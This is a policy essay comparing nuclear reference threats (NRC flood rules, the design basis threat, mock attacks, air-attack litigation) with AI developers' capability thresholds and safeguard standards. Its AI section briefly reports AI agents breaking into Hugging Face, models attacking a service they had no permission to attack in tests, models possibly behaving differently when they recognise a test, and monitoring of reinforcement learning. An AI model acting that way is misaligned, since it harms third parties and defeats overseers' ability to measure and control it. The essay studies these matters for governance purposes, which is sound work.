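The rule's least demanding part covers whether the equipment would survive. Operators must give it "reasonable protection" against natural events as severe as those in the plant's design basis. After Fukushima, the NRC told operators to recalculate their plants' flood and earthquake hazards, and some of the new values were higher than the originals. NRC staff proposed that the rule require operators to account for the new values. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement and deal with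 the higher hazards plant by plant.

The majority's approach can work if the NRC examines each plant carefully and orders changes where needed. It also avoids imposing requirements on every plant for a problem that only some have. But the two dissenting commissioners had the stronger argument about flooding. If a pump is in a building that only needs to withstand the design-basis flood, a higher flood could disable both the pump and the equipment it is meant to replace.

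The rule may change again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026. The order did not single out the protection of emergency equipment, but a revision that broad could strengthen, keep or weaken it.

### A severe-case study that binds nobody

The typical failure of severe-case analysis is that a study finds a serious weakness but nobody has to fix it or explain why not. Under TPL-007-2, an operator could have predicted cascading failures in the supplemental storm, considered some remedies and done nothing.

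In 2002 a Japanese government panel concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench, including the part near the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used that assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to examine the method, and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO reported the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

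Experts disagreed about the panel's assessment. In 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, after lower courts found that they could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty to be criminally responsible. But this uncertainty was a better reason to delay building a huge sea wall than to do nothing. Watertight doors and a few generators on higher ground would have cost far less and could have helped even if the estimate was wrong by several metres.

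More research is often a sensible response to an uncertain result, and NERC had a similar reason to wait. But research can always continue, which could delay a decision indefinitely. An agency can limit the delay by naming who will decide, setting a date for the decision and requiring cheap temporary protection until then. TPL-007-4 does some of this by setting deadlines for corrective plans and requiring advance approval of extensions.

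A decision to change nothing can also be a proper outcome if someone takes responsibility for it and gives reasons that others can check. The NRC gave no such reasons in its reply to the railways' association about the Casselton fire, and it assigned nobody any further work.

### Choosing a response

An agency can best start by checking whether the predicted harm, after allowing for uncertainty, exceeds the acceptance limit. If it does, the choice of response depends on how many operators have the weakness, how suddenly the safeguard fails and whether anyone can keep the hazard away. The agency can combine responses, for example by adding an operating rule immediately while it decides whether to raise the reference threat.

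| Response | When it fits | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the reference | Most operators face worse events often enough to matter, and they can afford to meet a higher standard | Building Onagawa on high ground | Operators with little exposure also pay, and a still larger event may come |
| Add a scenario | The reference misses a particular kind of harm, and analysts can describe that harm well enough to test for it | The 12 V/km local peak in TPL-007 | Operators assess the scenario but do not fix what they find |
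| Add an operating rule | The harm requires two things to be in the same place, and someone can keep them apart | The railways' tunnel passing rule | People break the rule, or its owner changes it |
| Add a layer of protection | The safeguard fails suddenly beyond the reference, or nobody can predict how large the event will be | Portable pumps and generators under 10 CFR 50.155 | The same event disables the added layer |
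| Change nothing and publish the reasons | The predicted harm is within the limit even after allowing for uncertainty, or the event is rarer than a cut-off set in advance | The container fire test after the four fire studies | The reasons go out of date and nobody has recorded what should reopen the decision |

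## Handling a reference threat that can adapt

Unlike fires or solar storms, attackers can respond to a nuclear plant's defences by bringing more people, waiting for a better moment or choosing another target. The NRC's rules have nevertheless included a reference threat for attackers since 1979, called the design basis threat. It is the hypothetical force that operators must defend against with "high assurance".

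After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC made the reference threat more demanding, first through orders in April 2003 whose details were secret. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) then turned those orders into a public rule and answered 919 public comments.

### The attackers in the rule

Power reactors must guard against radiological sabotage, which means damaging a plant to release radioactive material. Factories that handle uranium or plutonium suitable for weapons must also guard against theft.

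The saboteurs described in the rule are well trained and willing to kill or be killed, and they know which equipment to damage. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, have help from an insider, and can come by land or water. They can also use a vehicle bomb or a cyber attack. The defence must work whether they arrive as one group, as several groups or as individuals at separate entrances.

The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the vehicle bomb are in separate documents, which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. The NRC can update these documents without changing the public rule, as long as the changes fit the rule's wording. It also loosened that wording by shortening "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons to "including", which removed the upper limit on weapons from the public text.

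This lets the agency respond quickly to new intelligence and avoids telling attackers what they would have to exceed. But the NRC describes the secret documents as guidance and says that only the public rule is legally binding. The numbers that determine how demanding the threat is were therefore not in the text the public could comment on. Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. Industry commenters also objected, and wanted the rule to incorporate the documents so that they would have a say in changes. The NRC replied, correctly, that people could still suggest how many attackers plants should face, and that many had. But they could not tell whether the NRC's own number was too low.

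### Where the operator's duty stops

The NRC says the threat is not a worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks someone could imagine. It chose the largest force it thought private guards could reasonably defend against. Guards generally have only the weapons civilians may own, and the law reserves the most powerful weapons for the military and police.

Under a separate rule from 1967, plants need not protect themselves against "an enemy of the United States". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, officials feared at the time that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. The NRC treats this limit as distinct from the reference threat. An attack can exceed the reference threat whether or not a foreign state is behind it, and the agency could raise the reference if guards gained better means of defence.

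The reference threat therefore depends partly on what defenders can do. The same approach to fires would set the test temperature according to what container makers could build a container to withstand. Under this reasoning, the NRC would have no grounds to ask more of operators if attackers grew stronger while guards' legal powers stayed the same. Not asking operators to do the impossible is sensible, but someone else then has to deal with the stronger attackers.

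Several commenters asked the NRC to define where the operator's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The agency answered that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable" and that operators, police and federal agencies should combine their resources in as many situations as possible. It expected guards facing a stronger force to keep fighting "with a graded reduction in effectiveness".

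The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, argued in a letter to the NRC's chairman that outside help would come too late. The security experts it consulted thought a suicidal attack would be over within minutes, but an outside police team would need an hour and a half or more to arrive and start fighting. Other commenters made a similar point about big cities. The NRC replied that the Department of Homeland Security was leading reviews of each site's defences with local police and emergency services, and that the reviews had already produced cheap improvements.

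The reply gave no response times, which matter most here because outside forces can help stop an attack only if the plant can delay the attackers until those forces arrive. The NRC also said that the capabilities of outside responders were beyond the scope of the rule. That is hard to defend, because the limit on the operator's duty assumes that others will handle threats beyond that limit.

Some commenters proposed replacing private guards with federal ones. The NRC estimated that this would take more than 7,000 new federal workers and could cost over $1 billion a year. It also worried that plant staff and federal guards would answer to different commanders during an emergency. These objections are reasonable, but they do not show that outside help would arrive in time.

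### Why past attacks are a weaker guide than past fires

To choose the number of attackers, the NRC analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including a few very large ones. It compared the results with the small number of known attacks on protected facilities. But attackers choose the size of their group to suit the target. Records of attacks on lightly defended places show how many people the attackers thought they needed there, which may be far fewer than they would send against a nuclear plant.

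The rate of attacks also depends on the defences. Suppose 100 groups are considering an attack on a plant, and only five could bring a larger force than the reference threat. If all 100 attacked, 5% of the attacks would be exceedances. If strong defences deterred 90 of the weaker groups, only ten would attack, and half of those attacks would be exceedances. The reference would then look much less adequate, even though the defences had prevented 90 attacks. If the remaining weaker groups knew the limit, they might join forces until they could exceed it.

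Better defences can deter attacks, an advantage that fire protection lacks because a better container does not prevent fires. But deterrence also means that analysts cannot assume the past rate of severe attacks will continue after the defences change.

Evidence about attackers' intentions is also limited. *Nuclear Power* (2006), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that intelligence specific to nuclear plants was very limited. Intelligence officials had no information contradicting the number of attackers the NRC assumed, but they stressed how uncertain the size of a future attack was.

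Courts have disagreed about whether an attack is likely enough for the NRC to consider its environmental effects. When the NRC approved fuel storage at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, it called the possibility of an attack "remote and speculative". In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found this hard to reconcile with the agency's "top to bottom" security review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Review of Terrorist Threat to Reactor Ordered*. An agency can consistently prepare for an event it thinks unlikely, but it should explain how unlikely and on what evidence. In 2009 another appeals court ruled that the NRC did not have to consider terrorism when it renewed the licence of a plant in New Jersey. The NRC's June 2026 proposal to organise its security rules around "credible risks" would make such judgements more important.

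### What mock attacks can show

The NRC tests each plant's defences with a mock attack at least every three years. A trained team tries to reach a "target set", a group of components whose loss could cause a radioactive release. Both sides fire blanks and use lasers to record hits. The guards know the several-hour period in which the attack will come, but not what form it will take.

These exercises can reveal serious weaknesses. At one site GAO observed, some or all of the attackers got into the protected area in each of three scenarios, and they may have reached their targets in two. The site's security had looked impressive and resembled that of other plants. The operator spent $37 million on improvements, and after a second round of exercises, the NRC concluded that the site's defense had been adequate.

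Mock attacks are less useful for measuring how reliable a defence is. The Congressional Research Service reports that the NRC carried out 23 of these inspections in 2012. Eleven found deficiencies, most of them minor, and in one exercise the attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set. If every inspection had the same chance of such a result, one in 23 would be consistent with a true chance between 0.1% and 22%.

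The evidence for any single plant is much weaker. To show with 95% confidence that the reference attackers would succeed less than 5% of the time, a plant would have to defeat 59 mock attacks in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. At three attacks per inspection and one inspection every three years, that would take about 60 years. "High assurance" therefore has to depend largely on expert judgement about the plant's defences.

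Some parts of the defence also go untested. GAO noted that an exercise ends when the guards stop the attack, so at a plant with strong outer defences the NRC may never see how the inner defences perform. At one site, a lapse in secrecy may have let the guards learn about the scenario beforehand. GAO also suggested varying the exercises' starting times.

Guards who expect a mock attack have reason to stay alert, so scheduled exercises reveal little about an ordinary night shift. In 2007, after a television station broadcast video of inattentive guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, an NRC inspection confirmed that guards had been inattentive repeatedly. A scheduled exercise would probably not have revealed these lapses, though the agency concluded that they had not significantly weakened the plant's security.

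Critics also questioned the attackers' independence, because Wackenhut, which managed the mock attack team, guarded many of the plants. The NRC answered that it designed and judged the exercises itself, and that no team member could attack his or her own plant. These measures deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company could still have a commercial interest in its guards doing well.

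The mock attackers that GAO observed used the capabilities in the reference threat. Such exercises provide evidence about how guards would perform against that threat, but they don't test the NRC's claim that guards would lose effectiveness only gradually against a stronger one.

### How the NRC settled on the revised threat

GAO found the process behind the 2003 revision generally logical. NRC staff tracked what terrorists had done around the world and used a screening method to decide which capabilities to include. In January 2003 they sent a draft to outside parties, including the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

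The institute objected that some plants did not have enough land to keep a vehicle bomb of the proposed size at a safe distance, and that some of the weapons would be too expensive to defend against. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had suggested and dropped several weapons. The industry wanted another weapon removed, but the staff kept it because terrorists had used it widely since the 1970s.

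NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence and of what was reasonable to require. They said they had consulted the industry while still developing the threat so that they could respond faster to the 2001 attacks. They also said that most vehicle bombs in past attacks were smaller than the one in the final threat. GAO said the process made it look as though the industry had dictated the result, but did not claim that it had. The final bomb size matched the one the industry had proposed, which is a good reason for that suspicion even if the smaller size was defensible.

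The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use against an American plant. They gave no collective reason, and their voting record showed that individual commissioners relied on different considerations, including cost and practicality. GAO recommended that they adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably handle, and that an office other than the threat assessment section collect the industry's views.

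In 2007 the NRC wrote that the law barred it from considering cost when deciding what protection is adequate, and that it had not done so in the new rule. This is hard to reconcile with the commissioners' votes in 2003, because the rule largely made the requirements of the 2003 orders permanent. The agency did accept that cost could influence the detailed guidance on how operators meet the rule.

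### The comparison with nineteen attackers

POGO wrote that plants had to prepare for three attackers before 2001 and only five afterwards, although nineteen men took part in the attacks of 11 September. The NRC does not disclose the number. In reply to similar comments, it noted that the government's 2001 terrorism report counted "four separate but coordinated aircraft hijackings", while the FBI treated the attacks as one act by four teams. It said it had considered both views in its statistical analysis.

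The nineteen hijackers were split into four teams, an average of just under five each, so POGO's figure, if correct, would match one team. Unlike separate accidental fires, the teams could have been coordinated, and their leaders could have combined them against one plant. Counting the hijackings separately therefore fairly describes what happened that day, but it is a poor guide to how many people the same organisation could have sent against a single target.

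POGO also argued that private guards at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites had to prepare for a threat more than three times as large. This seriously challenges the NRC's reasoning, since it suggests that private guards can do more than the agency assumed. But the department's reactors are a closer comparison, and *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, a University of Texas presentation (Kuperman and Kirkham, 2013), notes that the department sets a lower threat for them. GAO compared the two agencies' threats for sabotage alone and still found the NRC's generally less rigorous, so part of POGO's criticism holds.

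### Air attack and the court case

In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to consider twelve factors when it revised the reference threat, including attacks from the air. About 820 public comments favoured shielding reactors with a barrier such as "beamhenge", a design made of steel beams and cables. The NRC considered air attack but left it out of the rule. It said that stopping an aircraft takes military weapons and is a job for the armed forces and the agencies responsible for aviation security.

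Operators still had to limit the damage from a crash. The NRC had ordered them in 2002 to plan for losing large areas of a plant to fire or explosion. It rejected the barriers because it thought these measures were enough. It cited engineering studies of a limited number of plants, which found that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and cause a release that affected public health. The full studies were not public, so outsiders could not check them.

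The public interest group Public Citizen and a local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, challenged the rule in the Ninth Circuit. New York filed its own petition, and California supported the challenge. In *Brief for Petitioners Public Citizen, Inc*, Nelson and Rosenbaum (2007) argued that the NRC had not explained how it decided what private guards could reasonably handle. They also argued that this standard covertly introduced cost considerations, and that planning for a threat chosen to suit the guards might not be enough to protect the public.

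The court rejected the challenge in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* in July 2009. According to Courthouse News, the court reasoned that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection", so operators need not defend against every possible attack. One judge dissented in part, according to the opinion by Hall (2009). The ruling meant the NRC could lawfully leave air attack out of the rule, but it did not establish that existing plants would withstand a crash.

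A month before the ruling, the NRC had published a separate rule that applied to new reactors but not existing ones. Designers of new reactors must show that if a large airliner hits the plant, the spent fuel will remain safe and either the core will stay cool or the containment will stay intact.

### Three alternatives to a single threat

Kuperman and Kirkham criticise the NRC's approach for ignoring how attackers respond to defences, and for setting the threat well below the largest credible one. They also find problems with each of the main alternatives.

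With tiered threat levels, a country would protect some sites against the largest credible threat from a non-state group, others against the largest threat it could afford to defend against, and the rest against an international minimum. This would help poorer countries spend limited money where it matters most. However, an attack on a weakly protected site could harm people in other countries, and published tiers would show attackers which sites were easiest to attack.

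In a game-theoretic approach, the planner estimates each possible attack's chance of success, the damage it would do and how much the attacker would value that damage. The planner then distributes defences so that no target is more attractive to the attacker than another. If the attacker's expected payoff is the product of these factors, an attack with a 10% chance of success and damage worth 100 to the attacker has a payoff of 10, the same as one with a 50% chance and damage worth 20. Strengthening only the first target would therefore push the attacker towards the second.

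This method accounts for adaptation, which a fixed threat does not, but it depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If the attacker valued the damage at the second target at 60, its payoff would be 30 and the defences would be in the wrong place. Kuperman and Kirkham add that the method assumes attackers are well informed, although defenders work hard to keep them ignorant, and that it would require one authority to coordinate the defence of all targets, including non-nuclear ones. The method is more useful for checking whether a new defence will just move the danger elsewhere than for setting a legal requirement.

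The remaining alternative is security culture, which means training all employees to notice and prevent breaches. It could help with the inattention that scheduled exercises don't reveal, but it cannot replace guards and barriers.

Kuperman and Kirkham prefer to keep a design basis threat and make it the same for every American nuclear facility that could cause a catastrophe. Operators would have to defeat a smaller part of it, and government forces would have to deal with the larger threat. This would give the government a defined force to plan against, which the NRC's flexible approach does not. The arrangement would work only if government forces were close enough to arrive in time, and the presentation's estimate of an hour and a half for a police tactical team suggests that many are not.

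### Practical rules for a threat that adapts

An agency should record the threat its analysts consider plausible separately from the threat operators must defeat. The NRC's staff and commissioners mixed the two in 2003, so readers could not tell whether they had removed a weapon because attackers were unlikely to use it or because guards could not stop it. Separate records show which part of the plausible threat someone other than the operators must cover. Both records can stay secret as long as cleared reviewers outside the agency can compare them.

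The agency should also set review dates and say in advance which events will prompt an earlier review. Suitable events include an attack by an unusually large group on a protected site, the spread of a new weapon, and a change in the weapons that guards may use. The NRC's staff normally report on threats to the commissioners twice a year, but changes to the requirements take much longer. The NRC issued its revised threat more than 19 months after the 2001 attacks, and operators had until October 2004, just over three years after them, to put their new plans into effect.

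A review also needs a rule for when the decision-makers deadlock. In January 2009, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, NRC staff proposed adding capabilities to the secret part of the threat. The commissioners split two to two with one seat vacant, so the proposal failed. An agency could require those who opposed the change to explain their reasons in writing, and hold a new vote once the seat is filled.

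Some severe cases should remain unannounced. If operators know every scenario, they may neglect other threats, and attackers may learn the scenarios too. The NRC already hides the details of its mock attacks. To find out whether a defence weakens gradually or collapses suddenly, it could also occasionally use a force stronger than the reference and let some exercises continue after the outer defences have won. It would be unfair to penalise an operator for losing to attackers that the rule does not cover. The agency could publish how many such tests it ran without describing them.

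Finally, the agency should assign responsibility in writing for threats that exceed the reference threat. For each severe case, it should state who must respond, how quickly they can arrive and how long the operator must hold out until then. Joint exercises can check whether those times are realistic. The NRC came closest to this with air attack. It named the federal agencies that would try to stop the aircraft and made operators responsible for limiting the damage. In March 2006 it rehearsed the federal roles with the Department of Homeland Security, the military and the FBI. It declined to divide responsibility in a similar way for a ground attack larger than the reference threat.

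## Fixed capability thresholds for AI models and what lies above them

AI developers set capability thresholds and safeguard standards in advance. A capability threshold describes something a model could do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. A safeguard standard describes the protections that a model with that capability needs and, in some cases, the attackers those protections must resist.

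A capability threshold works like the A2 limit in the rules for nuclear transport. A shipper whose package contents exceed that limit usually needs a Type B container. A safeguard standard works like the half-hour fire that the container must withstand. A model that crosses a capability threshold enters the class that needs stronger protection. This does not mean it has exceeded the reference threat, which is the set of attackers that the protection must stop.

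Nobody has a unit comparable to A2 for measuring dangerous ability in an AI model. With A2, a regulator can measure how far a package exceeds the limit and set stricter requirements. American rules, for example, require packages holding more than 100,000 A2 to also withstand water pressure equivalent to a depth of about 200 metres.

### How three developers word their thresholds

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine use capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The table lists three developers' 2025 thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

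| Developer and level | Who would get the help | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
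| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them to obtain and use such weapons |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons, for example by designing new ones |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Give help that adds expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |

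None of these thresholds contains a number like 800°C, so two careful evaluators could run the same tests and disagree about whether the model's help was "meaningful" or "significant".

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do fix the baseline, though, which matters because small increases add up. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the previous model. An evaluator who compares each model only with its predecessor sees a small increase every time. After five models the novice's chance is ten points higher, which only a comparison with a fixed starting point shows.

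The thresholds also trigger different duties. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as opening unprecedented ones. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release. The duty starts earlier because someone could steal an unreleased model, its developer's staff could misuse it, or it could cause harm by itself.

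Governments have begun to build on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds and how they assess them, but it lets the companies set the levels.

### The attackers that safeguards need not stop

METR found that the policies generally call for protecting a model's weights against more sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's safeguards.

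Anthropic was clearest about which attackers its safeguards had to cover. Its 2025 policy required a model at the CBRN-3 threshold to be protected against criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. The requirement excluded sophisticated insiders, state programmes that single out Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-like resources that can build new attacks from zero-days (software flaws unknown to the defenders).

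Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used the RAND Corporation's scale of security levels, which runs from level 1, meant to stop amateurs, to level 5, meant to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. The framework recommended level 2 for models at its CBRN and cyber thresholds. Level 2 is meant to stop professional hackers who make a moderate, opportunistic effort, so it does not cover determined criminal syndicates or state operations. For models that could automate AI research, the framework recommended levels 3 and 4. OpenAI's framework instead listed types of control, such as restricted access and layered defences, and did not specify which attackers it covered and which it excluded.

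Leaving out the strongest states is defensible because, as the NRC argues for its design basis threat, there are limits to what a private company can do. Excluding other attackers depends on a factual assumption that may not stay true. Anthropic could leave out non-state groups with new zero-day attacks because so few seemed able to mount them. By definition, a model at OpenAI's Critical level can find and exploit zero-days without human intervention. If such a model became widely available without effective safeguards, many more groups could do what the ten excluded groups could do, and the standard would cover a smaller share of plausible attackers even if its wording stayed the same.

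A model that crosses a cyber threshold could strengthen the attackers that its safeguards are meant to stop, whereas the contents of a fuel container do not make railway fires hotter. The model's developer should therefore review the list of attackers in its safeguard standards, including the standards that protect its other models.

These lists also leave out a kind of threat, because they name only people. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the threat came from the models themselves. Google DeepMind's framework does have separate thresholds for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

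### A scale that ends at Critical

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* sets out the two ways for a model to qualify, each of which is enough:

- With tools but no human involvement, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them.
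- Given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

OpenAI's rules then require the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The halt can end once the safeguards are specified, although the framework separately requires them to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had paused work on Astra by mid-August, before the designation, because the model might meet the threshold.

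In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold, to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws, which it also rated Critical. Critical is the highest rating on OpenAI's scale, so all three models share it despite some large differences between them.

The differences show up in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote system. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and Astra 42.4%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had rated High, scored 32.1%. The gap between the two Critical models is more than half the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber. ExploitGym does not determine the rating, and Astra refuses some requests of this kind, which may lower its score.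 But Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber did better on most cyber tasks even when Astra attempted them.

Results on real software suggest that the extra ability matters. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser after Mozilla, its maker, had hardened the code with several generations of advanced models. They also built exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

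Terra differs in price, which is not part of either condition for Critical. OpenAI says that Terra matches Astra on a test of professional tasks at one-tenth of the price per token (a token is a short piece of text). That test does not measure cyberattacks, but suppose two models each had a 5% chance of completing some attack and one cost a tenth as much to run. An attacker could make ten attempts with the cheaper model for the price of one with the other. If the attempts were independent and no safeguard stopped them, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

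In practice, OpenAI treats the three models differently. Terra is widely available with the protections built for Astra, while GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, a programme for authorised security work. These decisions may be sensible, but OpenAI makes them model by model, and no published level sets out in advance what a model far above the threshold would require.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, addresses this problem. Under Measure 4.1, a developer must define risk tiers for each major risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. Neither of OpenAI's two cyber levels can serve as that tier for Astra, so the company would have to define one elsewhere. To be useful, a further level would also need its own duties, such as limiting access to vetted customers or keeping the model on isolated computers.

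OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The new version had apparently not replaced the old one by late October, when Help Net Security still used the definition of Critical from the April 2025 version.

In the meantime, OpenAI has added a requirement that starts below Critical. It now runs monitoring software during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. Constantin reports that the software checks every token, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and requires about 20% more computing. Using a known model as the benchmark avoids vague words such as "meaningful", but somebody still has to judge a new model's ability correctly to decide whether to monitor it. OpenAI had underestimated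 what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, and so had not monitored it.

On Anthropic's scale for chemical and biological weapons, the lower level, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and the higher level, CB-2, concerns help with new ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This places Opus 5.5 between two thresholds, whereas Astra is only known to be above one.

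That is more informative, but it does not show how close the model is to CB-2. The distinction can be fine. In June 2026, Anthropic said that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards, yet concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. The levels also need checking again for each release. Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

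### Why the distance above a threshold is hard to measure

Adding levels would help only if evaluators could tell them apart, and their tests tend to be too easy to distinguish the most capable models. METR's best-known measure is a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least 16 hours" and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

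As a simplified example, suppose that each doubling of a task's length halves a model's odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The model's horizon is the task length at which these odds are 1, so it equals the length of a task multiplied by the odds of success on it. Suppose also that two models each attempt 20 eight-hour tasks.

| Tasks solved | 95% range for the success rate | Estimated horizon | 95% range for the horizon |
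|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% | 8 hours | 3 to 21 hours |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% | 72 hours | 17 to 640 hours |

The top of the range is about seven times the bottom for the weaker model and 37 times for the stronger one. If a model solved all 20 tasks, its range would have no upper limit. The estimate also depends increasingly on the assumption about odds, which nobody has checked for tasks much longer than those in the test.

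Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to prepare because people have to attempt them first to measure how long they take. Twenty tasks of 100 hours, with three people attempting each, would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. By the time the tasks were ready, newer models might be too capable for them.

Tests on real software have no such ceiling, but their results are hard to compare over time. Once Mozilla fixes the 81 flaws, the next model will search a version of Firefox in which flaws are harder to find. If it finds 40, it could be weaker than GPT-6 Cyber or much stronger. A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently, which still worries OpenAI, according to The Insider.

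There is no way to convert six extra points on ExploitGym, or even a perfect score, into the number of hospitals or power stations that attackers could disrupt. With heat, by contrast, engineers can calculate the temperature of a seal and use it to roughly estimate a leak.

### Thresholds stated as risk

If harm is what matters, a developer could set its limit in terms of harm, as Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold directly sets how much risk is too much. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

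Estimating risk directly has a clear advantage over using a capability threshold when the same ability can be more or less dangerous in different circumstances. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers try to misuse a widely available model, its safeguards stop 99.9% of them, and anyone who gets through has a 20% chance of causing a serious incident. The expected number of incidents is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.2. A more capable model might give an attacker a 40% chance but be so restricted that on average only 0.1 attackers get access. Its expected number of incidents is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, a fifth as many, even though it would be considered more dangerous under a capability threshold.

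How a model tends to behave also affects risk. One version of ExploitGym includes a vulnerable service that the model has no permission to attack. GPT-6 Cyber attacked it in 0.07% of tests, compared with about 5% for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security. If the test reflects real use, GPT-6 Cyber is better at attacking but about 70 times less likely to attack something it should not. A threshold based on capability alone counts the added skill but not the improvement in behavior.

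But the expected number of incidents in the calculation with 1,000 attackers is hard to estimate reliably. If the safeguards stop 99% of attackers instead of 99.9%, it rises from 0.2 to 2. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. Real attempts would not be independent, because attackers would share whatever method worked. Even the 1975 reactor study, which could draw on records of failed pumps and valves, greatly understated its uncertainty, according to its reviewers. AI developers have far less data, and each has a commercial reason to prefer a lower estimate.

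Koessler and colleagues accepted this problem. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. Capability is easier to test than risk, and a developer can test it before release, when no record of misuse exists. Koessler and colleagues also thought that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is too much, because regulators are more legitimate than companies.

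Their compromise is sound as long as somebody keeps the capability threshold linked to the estimates behind it. A threshold that rests on an estimate of 1,000 attackers and 99.9% effective safeguards needs revising when either number changes. The 1964 fire panel failed to record this kind of trigger for revision. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold includes some of this reasoning, because it refers to additional expected harm, but it does not specify an amount.

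### Proposals to tie capability to safeguards

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed that developers should go beyond certain levels of capability only when their safeguards were good enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down. He outlines five principles for a law:

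1. Developers assess the risks of new frontier models, including when they start training them or using them internally.
2. Government agencies or approved third parties test and audit the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

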